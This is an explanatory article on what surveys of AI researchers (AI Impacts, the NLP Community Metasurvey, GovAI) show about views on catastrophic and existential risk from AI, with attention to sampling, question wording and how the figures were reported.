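# What Different Groups of AI Researchers Think About Catastrophic Risk from AI

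## How AI researchers are surveyed, and what conference authors said

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control of the future away from people. Some AI researchers consider this one of the most serious problems in the world, while others consider it science fiction or a distraction from harms AI already causes. Nobody can measure the risk directly, so journalists, politicians and campaigners on both sides often rely on polls of researchers.

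Such polls are fairly weak evidence of how large the risk is. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, as the people who run the largest surveys admit. The polls are much better evidence of what researchers believe, which matters because people arguing about AI policy often claim that most experts are worried, or that no serious expert is.

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which since 2016 has repeatedly questioned people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. Its most quoted result is that the middle respondent put the chance of extinction, or something comparably bad, at 5%. Other teams have questioned language researchers, members of AI societies, safety specialists and company staff, and their results can seem to contradict the 5% figure. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences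 in how each team chose its respondents and worded its questions.

### Who gets asked, and who answers

There is no register of AI researchers, so anyone who wants to poll them has to start from some other list of names, called the sampling frame. The list might be everyone who published at a certain conference last year, or the members of a professional society. A frame of conference authors includes a first-year doctoral student with one joint paper but excludes an engineer who trains large models at a company and never publishes.

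The response rate is the share of invited people who answered. For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of those addresses, 1,607 failed and 18,459 worked. 2,778 people responded, a rate of 15% if everyone who started the survey is counted. About 95% of them finished, so the rate for completed surveys is about 14%.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who don't reply would have answered differently from those who do. This is called nonresponse bias. Suppose 15% of invitees reply, and 40% of those give AI at least a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity. If only 20% of the people who didn't reply would have said the same, the true figure for all invitees is 23%, not 40%. A larger survey would have the same problem if the same kinds of people replied.

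### Three kinds of question

Surveys about AI risk mostly rely on three sorts of question:

- A probability question calls for a number: "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction?"
- An agreement question calls for a yes or no, or a point on a scale: "Do you agree that a catastrophe caused by AI is plausible?"
- A top-worry question calls for a single choice: "Which possible effect of AI worries you most?"

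A researcher could consistently put the chance of AI killing everyone at 3%, agree that catastrophe is plausible, and name misinformation as their main worry. A 3% chance is enough to call catastrophe plausible, and misinformation is already here. So most researchers in one survey may call catastrophe plausible while few in another name extinction as their main worry, even if both groups hold the same views. Much of the argument over what AI researchers think comes from comparing answers to different kinds of questions.

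When a survey asks for probabilities, whoever reports the results must also choose how to summarize hundreds of answers as one number. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.2%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 80%, the mean would drop to 7.2% but the median would still be 5%.

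### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 results do not seem to be out. Its 2025 *FAQ* on its methods lists them as coming soon. As late as November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers as the human benchmark for chatbots. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but that is a view about policy and does not update the 5% figure.

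The 2023 wave therefore remains the baseline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues) reports its results, and was published as a preprint in 2024 and in peer-reviewed form in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

The sampling frame for the 2023 survey was everyone whose address the team could find and who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts wrote only to a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people responded. Adding venues seems to have made little difference to the results, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held very similar opinions to the full sample where Grace and colleagues checked.

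The team recruited respondents in October 2023. It first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone the reward. Most invitations went out on 15 October, four reminders followed, and the survey closed on 24 October. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong feelings about extinction would have less reason to opt in or out. Before launch, the team had test respondents talk through the questions aloud to check how they understood them. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, funded the project, and a good part of the money went to respondents.

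To cover more topics in a short survey, the team showed each respondent only some of the questions. Most questions went to a random fraction of the sample, so the number of answers to a given question is often far below 2,778. AI Impacts reports that 95% of respondents answered one of the three direct questions about extinction, and 97% answered a broader question about how advanced AI would turn out. Critics have sometimes mistaken the lower counts for evidence that people skipped the extinction questions.

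### What the conference authors answered

About half the sample received the main extinction question. They had to estimate how likely it is that progress in AI will wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Because the question included disempowerment, a respondent could give a high number while expecting every human to survive under the permanent control of machines.

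A quarter of the sample was asked about one possible cause of the same outcome, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last quarter got the main question with a time limit added, "within the next 100 years".

All respondents received the broader question. They were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction given as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

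| Outcome | Answers in 2023 | Median | Mean | Mean in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
| The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 14% |

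Two of the rows are inconsistent with each other. People asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave higher numbers than people asked about extinction from AI by any route, even though the broader outcome includes the narrower one and must be at least as likely. Each group saw only its own question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result is a reason not to treat any of these figures as precise.

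The 2022 column is less informative than it looks, at least for the extinction questions, because only 149 people answered the main one that year. Between the two surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but answers on extinction barely changed. Opinion on extinction may really have been stable, but with so few answers in 2022, a shift of three points in either direction could easily go unnoticed.

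### Why the mean is three times the median

On the main question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. People quote both figures as "what AI researchers think". The mean is higher because some respondents gave answers far above the median. Kauk re-examined the 1,321 responses and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%, so at least one respondent in twenty answered zero or close to it, and at least one in twenty answered 70% or more.

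The most worried twentieth of respondents add more to the mean than the entire lower half of the sample. They gave 70% or above, which adds at least 3.5 points, while the half who gave 5% or less add at most 2.5 points (half of 5%). For the mean to reach 16.2%, the upper half of the sample must have averaged more than 27%.

The "extremely bad" question had the same median, 5%, but a mean of only 9%. Very high answers were rarer on this question, with about one respondent in ten giving 25% or more.

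Both averages are valid. The median is the middle researcher's forecast, and the mean is one simple way to pool all the forecasts if each is given equal weight. The median is the safer guide to what researchers believe, but the share of researchers above some threshold is better still, since it does not reduce a wide range of opinion to a single average. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. On the broader question, 58% gave it at least a 5% chance.

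Press coverage left out most of this detail. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on researchers giving AI a 5% chance of wiping out humanity. The article's objection is to how AI Impacts framed its questions. Even setting that objection aside, the headlines were misleading because 5% was only the median answer, and researchers disagreed widely. Some saw no danger at all, while others thought disaster more likely than not.

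Many respondents who expected AI to go well were also worried about catastrophe. On the broader question, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Estimates from other expert panels may not be directly comparable with these. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median of 10% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. That is twice the AI Impacts figure, but it applies only if AI capabilities progress rapidly by 2030, and it defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, a threshold far short of extinction.

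AI Impacts does not regard the survey's forecasts as very reliable. It argues that people used to say nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and that the answers show this to be false. The data clearly support this for the people who responded, whose median estimates were at least 5% in universities, in industry, and in every region the team compared. It is much less certain whether 5% is the right number for AI researchers in general.

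People who also consider surveys of other groups interpret the evidence in four main ways. Some conclude that serious concern about catastrophe is common across the field and not a peculiarity of one survey. Others put more weight on precaution, and point out that researchers want more safety work even when they think disaster is unlikely. Sceptics reply that most AI researchers, when free to choose what to worry about, pick something other than extinction. Some safety specialists argue that concern depends on knowing the arguments, and that many unworried researchers have never properly encountered them.

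## The view that serious concern is common: language researchers in 2022

The AI Impacts team believes that most AI researchers see a nontrivial risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe from AI. The team argues that most of the field considers the chance too high to ignore, not that most of it expects disaster, which is a more modest claim than headlines suggest. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that different worries about AI "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". On this view, a researcher who worries more about misinformation than extinction still adds to the case for caution.

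One survey is weak evidence about a whole field. The AI Impacts survey may have attracted unusually worried people, or its questions may have led respondents to give high numbers. A second survey, in which a different team asked a different group a different question, would help check whether concern is common. The NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022 comes close to this.

### A survey mostly about other things

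Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with written and spoken language. Its researchers work on translation, summarizing, question answering and, increasingly, large language models. By mid-2022 they had GPT-3 and PaLM to study, so they knew the technology behind ChatGPT before the public did.

In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023), mostly from New York University and the University of Washington, describe how they ran the survey. They copied the idea from philosophers, who had polled their own profession about its disputes and about what they thought their colleagues believed. The team drew up 32 statements on controversies in the field, tried them out on about 26 people, and reworded them in response to complaints. Only four of the 32 concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across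 most intellectual tasks) and AI's largest possible effects, and only one was about catastrophe. The others covered matters like the influence of private companies, anonymous peer review and the carbon footprint of training models. People with no interest in AI catastrophe had plenty of other reasons to take part, which makes the survey a useful complement to one about the future of AI.

The target group was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the field's main venues, which are run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this condition. The published results cover only those 327, who were about 5% of the 6,323 people eligible and were disproportionately American.

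Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. Michael and colleagues left out a neutral option so that people would have to pick a side. They instructed anyone with even a slight leaning to choose one of the weak answers, and gave "depends, leaning negative" as an example of weak disagreement. People who couldn't choose could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer.

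The published percentages leave out everyone who chose one of those opt-out answers. Fewer than 20% of respondents did so on any statement, and fewer than 10% did on three quarters of the statements. Of the people who either agreed or disagreed with the catastrophe statement, 36% agreed. If nearly a fifth of the sample had opted out, that would be about 29% of all 327 respondents. The much-quoted 36% therefore represents between roughly 95 and 118 people.

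### What the 36% agreed to

According to the statement, it is "plausible" that a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" could happen this century as a result of decisions made by AI. Nearly every part of the statement is open to interpretation.

"Plausible" is the vaguest word in the statement. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have read it as "possible" and others as "likely", which is a very large difference for a global catastrophe. The word "could" weakens the statement further. A researcher who puts the chance at 1% might agree because that seems plausible enough, while another who puts it at 10% might disagree because catastrophe would still be unlikely. Respondents did not have to give a number, so the 36% who agreed cannot be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

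Respondents also interpreted the phrase about decisions made by AI differently. Some thought the idea of AI causing a nuclear war was ridiculous, since no one would hand it the "big red button". Others pointed out that AI wouldn't need the button, because in a tense enough crisis, a mistake by a system that supplied just one minor warning sign might be enough. This second scenario requires only a faulty tool that people trusted too much, not an AI that has its own goals or takes over. A respondent who had it in mind could therefore agree with the statement and still regard an AI takeover as fantasy. On a natural reading, the wording also excludes some dangers that safety specialists take seriously, such as a person deliberately using AI to help design a biological weapon, because a human makes that decision.

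In the 2022 survey, "this century" meant the next 78 years, which is close to the 100-year limit in one of the AI Impacts questions, though the main AI Impacts question had no time limit.

The comparison with nuclear war sets a very high bar for harm, but a lower one than extinction, because an all-out nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people and still leave survivors who eventually rebuild. The statement gave no death toll, so respondents had to decide for themselves how bad such a war would be. Michael and colleagues suspect that comparisons this extreme are too far outside most people's experience for them to give well-calibrated answers. They also think respondents may have answered an easier question than the one asked. For example, a busy person asked about transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution might instead answer whether AI will make things "very weird"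 fairly soon.

The 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a huge disaster this century. They did not say how likely such a disaster is, that it would kill everyone, or that AI would end up in charge, so it is wrong to cite the figure as the share of language researchers who fear extinction.

A clear majority of the respondents who agreed with the catastrophe statement were still optimistic about their own field. Of all respondents, 87% thought that future NLP research would be good for the world on balance, and 32% of these optimists called a catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of the few who expected the field to do no net good. Michael and colleagues suggest that the optimists who agreed either did not take "plausible" to mean "likely" or thought the possible benefits were big enough to outweigh the danger. AI Impacts found the same mixture of optimism and worry among conference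 authors a year later.

### How firm was the agreement?

The 36% includes both people who agreed and people who only weakly agreed. Michael and colleagues show the split in a coloured bar but give a number only for the total. They warn that the totals probably include many people who do not hold the opinion strongly.

The answers to another statement show how much this can matter. Thirty percent agreed that an "NLP winter", a fall of at least half in the field's funding and job opportunities, would come within ten years. Only 7% chose plain "agree", so more than three quarters of the apparent pessimists were just leaning that way. The catastrophe answers may have split differently, but it would be unwise to assume that all 36% were firmly convinced.

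The people who agreed may also have been worried about different things. Michael and colleagues used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds sets of answers that tend to rise and fall together. One set linked the belief that AGI deserves priority with the belief that the field is moving towards it. The catastrophe statement featured more prominently in a different set, which the team nicknamed "Deep Learning Pessimism". People who scored high on this set tended to think that most published NLP research is scientifically dubious and that attempts to explain how models work are on the wrong track. Some respondents may therefore have feared AI because they thought it was bad technology that people would rely on anyway, rather than because they expected it to become extremely capable. This evidence is only suggestive, because each set accounts for about 5% of the variation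 in answers, and people who agreed with the catastrophe statement were also somewhat more likely to agree with the ones about AGI.

### Complaints about the wording, and whether 36% is too low

The catastrophe statement drew a lot of criticism from respondents. Some thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all. They attributed every supposed decision by a machine to the people who chose the training data, designed the system, tested it or failed to test it, and put it to use.

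Michael and colleagues conclude from the first complaint that 36% underestimates how many respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. This is probably right, but "negative impacts" is a much broader category than catastrophe. A researcher who rejected the comparison to nuclear war and would have accepted a milder one is concerned about AI, but shouldn't be counted among people who think it might end civilization.

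The second complaint is more relevant to existential risk. Someone who thinks that AI could well lead to disaster, but through decisions made by humans, might have disagreed with the statement as worded but agreed with a looser phrase, such as "the use of AI". But "plausible" is vague, so some people who thought the danger was tiny probably agreed with the statement. The team showed everyone the same version, so there is no way to measure which effect was bigger.

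Michael and colleagues also doubt that the answers are purely sincere estimates. They suggest treating them as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", since agreeing with a provocative statement can be a way to side with a camp. This applies to all 32 statements, but it may matter more for AI catastrophe because people know which camp they belong to on that topic.

### Transformation was easier to accept than catastrophe

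In the same survey, 73% agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. 58% agreed that understanding AGI, including its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% thought that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards AGI. The team chose not to define AGI because someone would have objected to any definition, and told respondents to use whatever meaning they thought the field should adopt.

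The statement that 58% agreed with mentioned the benefits of AGI as well as its risks, so people who were enthusiastic about AGI rather than worried also had reason to agree. Of those who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% also thought that recent work was bringing it closer, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Even so, 23% of respondents accepted that AI could transform society but rejected AGI as a priority.

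The most useful comparison is with the statement about the Industrial Revolution, which used the same kind of hedged wording ("could plausibly") as the one about catastrophe and got twice as much support. If respondents had called anything plausible that was not strictly impossible, nearly all of them should have agreed with both statements. Instead, 64% of those who took a side on catastrophe rejected even this weak claim. Some of them were objecting to the wording, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

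Only about a third of the language researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a nuclear-scale catastrophe, which is a problem for the claim that *most* AI researchers see a serious risk. In the AI Impacts survey, at least half of those asked the main question put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5% or more. Anyone who believes that should normally be willing to call a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, so if the language researchers had thought like the conference authors in that survey, more than half should have agreed. They may have been less worried, or the phrase about AI decisions may have put them off. Some may also have expected the danger to come after 2100. The two surveys differ in too many ways to tell.

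The 36% is much better evidence for a weaker claim, that serious concern is common but not the majority view. A fringe belief would not attract a third of the established researchers who answer a general survey about their field. The result also did not come from a single demographic group, although women and members of underrepresented minorities agreed more often than average. Michael and colleagues call those who agreed a "substantial minority" and say the stakes are high enough for the field to discuss such risks in depth.

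### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

The "meta" in "metasurvey" refers to a second set of questions. At the end of each section, respondents guessed what share of the target group would agree or weakly agree with each statement. They chose one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%. To average the guesses, Michael and colleagues treated each one as the midpoint of its range, so 20–40% became 30%.

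| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
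| Future NLP research will be good for the world | 87% | 71% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |

Researchers badly misjudged each other's views on several subjects. They thought nearly half their colleagues believed that bigger models and more data would solve practically everything, when only 17% did. They also underestimated how many colleagues wanted to learn more from fields like linguistics and cognitive science. Michael and colleagues think public debate may have misled people by giving enthusiasts for scaling more attention than their numbers justified. Pessimists may also have received too much attention, since respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues thought the field does good.

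On catastrophe, by contrast, the average guess was almost exactly right. This counts against the popular claim that AI researchers are privately worried but keep quiet because the subject is embarrassing, since language researchers in 2022 should then have guessed too low. It also counts against another popular claim, that a handful of loud doomsayers have made concern look far more widespread than it is, which should have led these researchers to guess too high.

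The average guess of 37% is less accurate than it looks. The true figure was 36%, so the correct answer was the 20–40% range, which the team counted as 30%. The average therefore suggests that respondents guessed slightly high. Individual guesses were much worse than the average. Michael and colleagues' 2022 preprint of the same paper breaks down the errors across the whole survey by how confident respondents were. Even the most accurate group was off by 18.5 percentage points on average, and respondents who felt completely confident did worst, with an average error of 20.9 points. The average guess about catastrophe was close to the true figure because too-high and too-low guesses partly cancelled out, even though most researchers didn't know much about their colleagues' views.

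Comparing answers with guesses can also suggest which answers are correct. Dražen Prelec and colleagues have proposed that when only a well-informed minority knows the answer to a factual question, the best choice is often the one that is more popular than people expected. Those who know the truth also know that most people get it wrong, so they predict low support for their own answer, and its actual support exceeds the average prediction. This rule favors the belief that AI could transform society, which was 16 points more popular than expected, but it gives no added support to the catastrophe statement. Michael and colleagues caution against treating "surprisingly popular" answers as true here, because the method has a more mixed record on predictions about the future.

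### How the figure spread, and how old it is

Most people who know the 36% figure probably got it second-hand. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, a widely read collection of data about AI, reported that "only 36% feel that AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". That summary leaves out the word "plausible". Respondents also never saw the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which came from Michael and colleagues' short title for the statement.

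In April 2023 the business magazine Fortune reported the figure in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Bove, 2023), with a headline that credited the finding to "a third of researchers" and a new Stanford report. The survey was a year old, had been run by people at other universities, and covered only one branch of the field, but readers could easily have taken it for a new survey of AI researchers in general. The trade news site IT-Online, using data presented by the company Atlas VPN, went further. A third of the language researchers surveyed had called such a catastrophe plausible, but IT-Online wrote that over a third of credible experts "believe that AI will cause a nuclear-level catastrophe within this century".

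The survey closed about five months before the release of ChatGPT. At that time, only 17% of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods would solve practically any important problem in their field. Michael and colleagues noted in 2023 that opinions might already have shifted, since researchers were by then debating whether GPT-4 was a step towards AGI. No one seems to have repeated the survey, so its results are best read as a record of what language researchers thought shortly before ChatGPT came out.

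Conference authors' answers on extinction barely changed from before ChatGPT's release to after it, even though they came to expect powerful AI sooner. The same may be true of language researchers, though the 36% might be much higher today.

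## The view that researchers want more safety work, whatever their forecasts

The surveys of conference authors and language researchers were meant to measure whether people in the field expect a disaster, or at least find one plausible. Some people think this is the wrong thing to measure. A researcher can consider extinction very unlikely and still want more work on preventing it, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting their house to burn down. On this view, what researchers want done is a better guide to their concern than what they predict, and many more of them want extra precautions than expect a catastrophe.

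One argument for this view is that even a small chance of extinction can justify a lot of caution. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, so anyone who gives that estimate has good reason to want more safety research. Another is that researchers probably know whether they want more safety research, but few can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance of something that has never happened.

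Surveys that ask about precaution can also include people who refuse to make forecasts. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), told Scientific American that he turned down the AI Impacts survey because many of its questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His views are therefore missing from its averages, although he wants people to analyse AI's risks and make policy to reduce them.

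### One survey in two papers

The main evidence for this view is a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the researchers' views on policy, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports their predictions. Both papers describe the same survey, so they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

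The GovAI results also don't cover AI researchers outside the group that AI Impacts surveys. GovAI followed the sampling frame of the 2016 AI Impacts survey, inviting people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and recontacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. The two teams also partly overlapped, since Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the GovAI team had co-written the paper on the 2016 survey with Katja Grace.

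The team did most of the fieldwork between 16 September and 13 October 2019. A technical error left questions out of some people's surveys, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020. One respondent in ten won a $250 gift card. 524 people completed at least part of the survey. The 2021 paper gives a response rate of 17% of the 3,030 people contacted, while the 2022 paper gives 20% of the 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences.

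Zhang and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias by comparing public information about the respondents and 446 randomly chosen people who hadn't replied. A third of the respondents were doctoral students, compared with a fifth of the others, and respondents were less cited and more likely to work in universities. The team did not find these differences worrying, but they could not tell from public records whether the two groups had different opinions about AI.

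### Low odds of disaster, but strong support for safety research

The respondents were fairly optimistic. GovAI asked them about the long-run effect on humanity of "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Of the respondents, 373 gave probabilities for five outcomes. The median was 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". These figures add up to 75% rather than 100% because the median was calculated separately for each outcome.

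The 2% is lower than the 5% that AI Impacts got from a very similar question in 2023. Opinion may have shifted since, but the AI Impacts question also assumed more powerful machines, able to outdo people at every task.

GovAI then asked how much the technology industry, universities and governments should prioritize AI safety research "relative to today", and 68% said more or much more. Yet the respondents' combined forecast gave human-level AI only an even chance of arriving by 2060, about four decades away.

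Some of the people who wanted more safety research must have thought extinction very unlikely. At least half of those who answered the question about outcomes gave "extremely bad" a chance of 2% or less, and 68% of respondents wanted more safety research. If those who answered the outcomes question were typical of the whole sample, at least 18% of respondents were in both groups. The real overlap is probably larger, because it could be as low as 18% only if everyone who gave a higher chance also wanted more safety research.

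The same survey gives some support to the idea that forecasts are an unreliable measure of concern. When GovAI asked how many years it would take for human-level AI to become, say, 50% likely, respondents gave timelines 57% shorter than when it named the years and asked for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues caution that this result would not survive a correction for the number of comparisons they made, but the 2016 survey found the same pattern. Forecasts about specific achievements could also be far off. In 2016, researchers gave AI an even chance of beating a human benchmark on Atari games by late 2033, but DeepMind announced in March 2020 that its AI had done so. People who answered the GovAI survey about six months before the announcement still expected the achievement to take until 2024.

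Researchers didn't always underestimate progress, though. The 2016 group expected about four of the listed milestones by January 2022, but only two happened, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Whom researchers trusted, and what they refused to build

Support for precaution went beyond research funding. GovAI asked respondents how much they would trust various organizations to act in the public's best interests if each could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), with 2 meaning "a fair amount".

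| Organization | Average trust, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organizations, such as AAAI | 2.12 |
| An intergovernmental AI research organization similar to CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |
| Baidu | 0.50 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 |

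Each respondent rated only five organizations, so most of these averages are based on 100 to 135 answers, and the small gaps between OpenAI, Microsoft, DeepMind and Google may mean nothing. The gap between companies and scientific bodies is much larger. No company reached "a fair amount" of trust, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the organizations that did had only a small role in developing AI. Many respondents thus expected advanced AI to turn out well but had little trust in the companies most likely to build it, a concern that a question about extinction would not measure.

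Most respondents (58%) also strongly opposed researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select targets and fire without further human input. Fewer strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies (20%) or software for military logistics (6%). If their own organization decided to work on autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25% said they would speak out publicly.

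People often don't do what they tell a survey they would do, and saying you would quit over a hypothetical project has no consequences. But employees had recently protested a real one. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a US Defense Department project to develop computer vision for military operations, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Among GovAI's respondents, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

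This is good evidence that conference authors wanted limits on how people use AI. But it has little to do with whether AI might escape human control, since someone can object to a weapon precisely because it would do what its owners want.

### What wanting more safety research shows

The 68% figure has a similar problem. GovAI told respondents that AI safety research aims to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. It gave three examples: making algorithms interpretable to humans, making systems robust to unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, and making sure a system's behaviour matches its operator's true intentions. The last is close to what safety specialists call alignment, but all three are also ordinary engineering goals. Someone who builds self-driving car software and dismisses talk of extinction would still have good reason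 to want more of this research, because a car that fails in unfamiliar weather is dangerous and hard to sell.

Answers to another question suggest that many respondents had such problems in mind. GovAI asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully over the next ten years, again on a scale from 0 to 3. Bias in criminal justice scored highest at 2.59, just ahead of the safety of autonomous vehicles. Making sure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" came tenth with 2.35, although GovAI had described safety research in nearly the same words. The ten-year limit may have lowered its score, since few respondents expected human-level AI by then. Respondents did worry about large accidents, but ones well short of extinction. Preventing critical failures, such as a power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash,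 came third with 2.57.

The scores are also close together. Twelve of the 13 issues scored between 2.18 and 2.59, and only competition between the US and China fell below "somewhat important". When people rate almost everything as important, their ratings are weak evidence of how they would choose between the issues. The question about safety research had the same weakness, because respondents did not have to say what should get less money or attention in return.

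Support also seems to depend on how a survey describes safety research. The 2016 survey defined it as work mainly meant to minimize AI's risks rather than improve its capabilities, and its examples included research on long-term existential risks. Only 47% of respondents wanted it prioritized more. GovAI's definition left out existential risk, and support was 21 points higher. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the new definition may explain the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because AI Impacts, according to DailyAI, found about 70% support in 2023 and a large rise since 2016 in the share who wanted "much more".

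Precaution may stay popular even when a survey mentions catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. However, it is easier to agree with that than to support measures that would hinder researchers' work.

"More than today" is also a flawed measure of concern because the answer depends on how much safety research the respondent thinks is already happening. Someone who considers the danger small but believes that hardly anyone is working on it may answer "more", while someone who is very worried but thinks the field already has all the money it can use well may answer "about the same". So the 68% shows that most conference authors thought safety research was getting too little priority in 2019, but not that most were worried about catastrophe.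 The forecasts, despite their faults, are a better measure of that worry.

### When caution has a cost

Support for precautions that burden researchers would be stronger evidence. GovAI asked about "pre-publication review", in which lead and senior authors spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing potentially harmful work. The discussion must be able to change what they publish. GovAI told respondents to consider the drawbacks, including the time it would take researchers, and 59% still agreed that research institutions should do this, even though it could delay or block a paper. However, only 20% agreed strongly, and an hour's discussion is a small burden.

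Slowing AI development would be a far greater sacrifice for researchers than more safety work, since it could affect their funding, jobs and chances of making discoveries. It had much less support in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community*, about 35% of respondents wanted AI to develop more slowly than it was, about 35% wanted it to go faster, and 27% were happy with the current pace. Three times as many wanted it "much faster" as wanted it "much slower". About 70% of respondents wanted more safety research, so at least half of that group did not want a slowdown.

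A University College London survey found more caution about speed, though its question was different. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten of the AI researchers surveyed thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% thought it should. Rejecting the fastest possible pace is a weaker position than wanting AI to slow down. Few of these researchers seem to have been thinking mainly about extinction, since Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential threat as their biggest worry.

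Opinion may have shifted since then. In a survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, a majority favored slowing or stopping frontier development, but the survey's design is unknown, including its sample and question wording. If these were similar to those of AI Impacts, the result would be a large change from 35%. However, a survey of people already worried about AI could have produced the same result without anyone changing their mind. People can also support being able to slow down without supporting a slowdown now. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown.

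## The view that most AI researchers worry about other things

A researcher can want more safety research, put the chance of extinction at 5%, and still worry mainly about something else. Some sceptics think surveys about catastrophe mostly show that researchers will give an estimate or choose an answer when someone else brings up the subject. When researchers answer an open survey question about what worries them about AI, they name dozens of topics, most often criminals, careless users, fake news and lost jobs, and few mention extinction.

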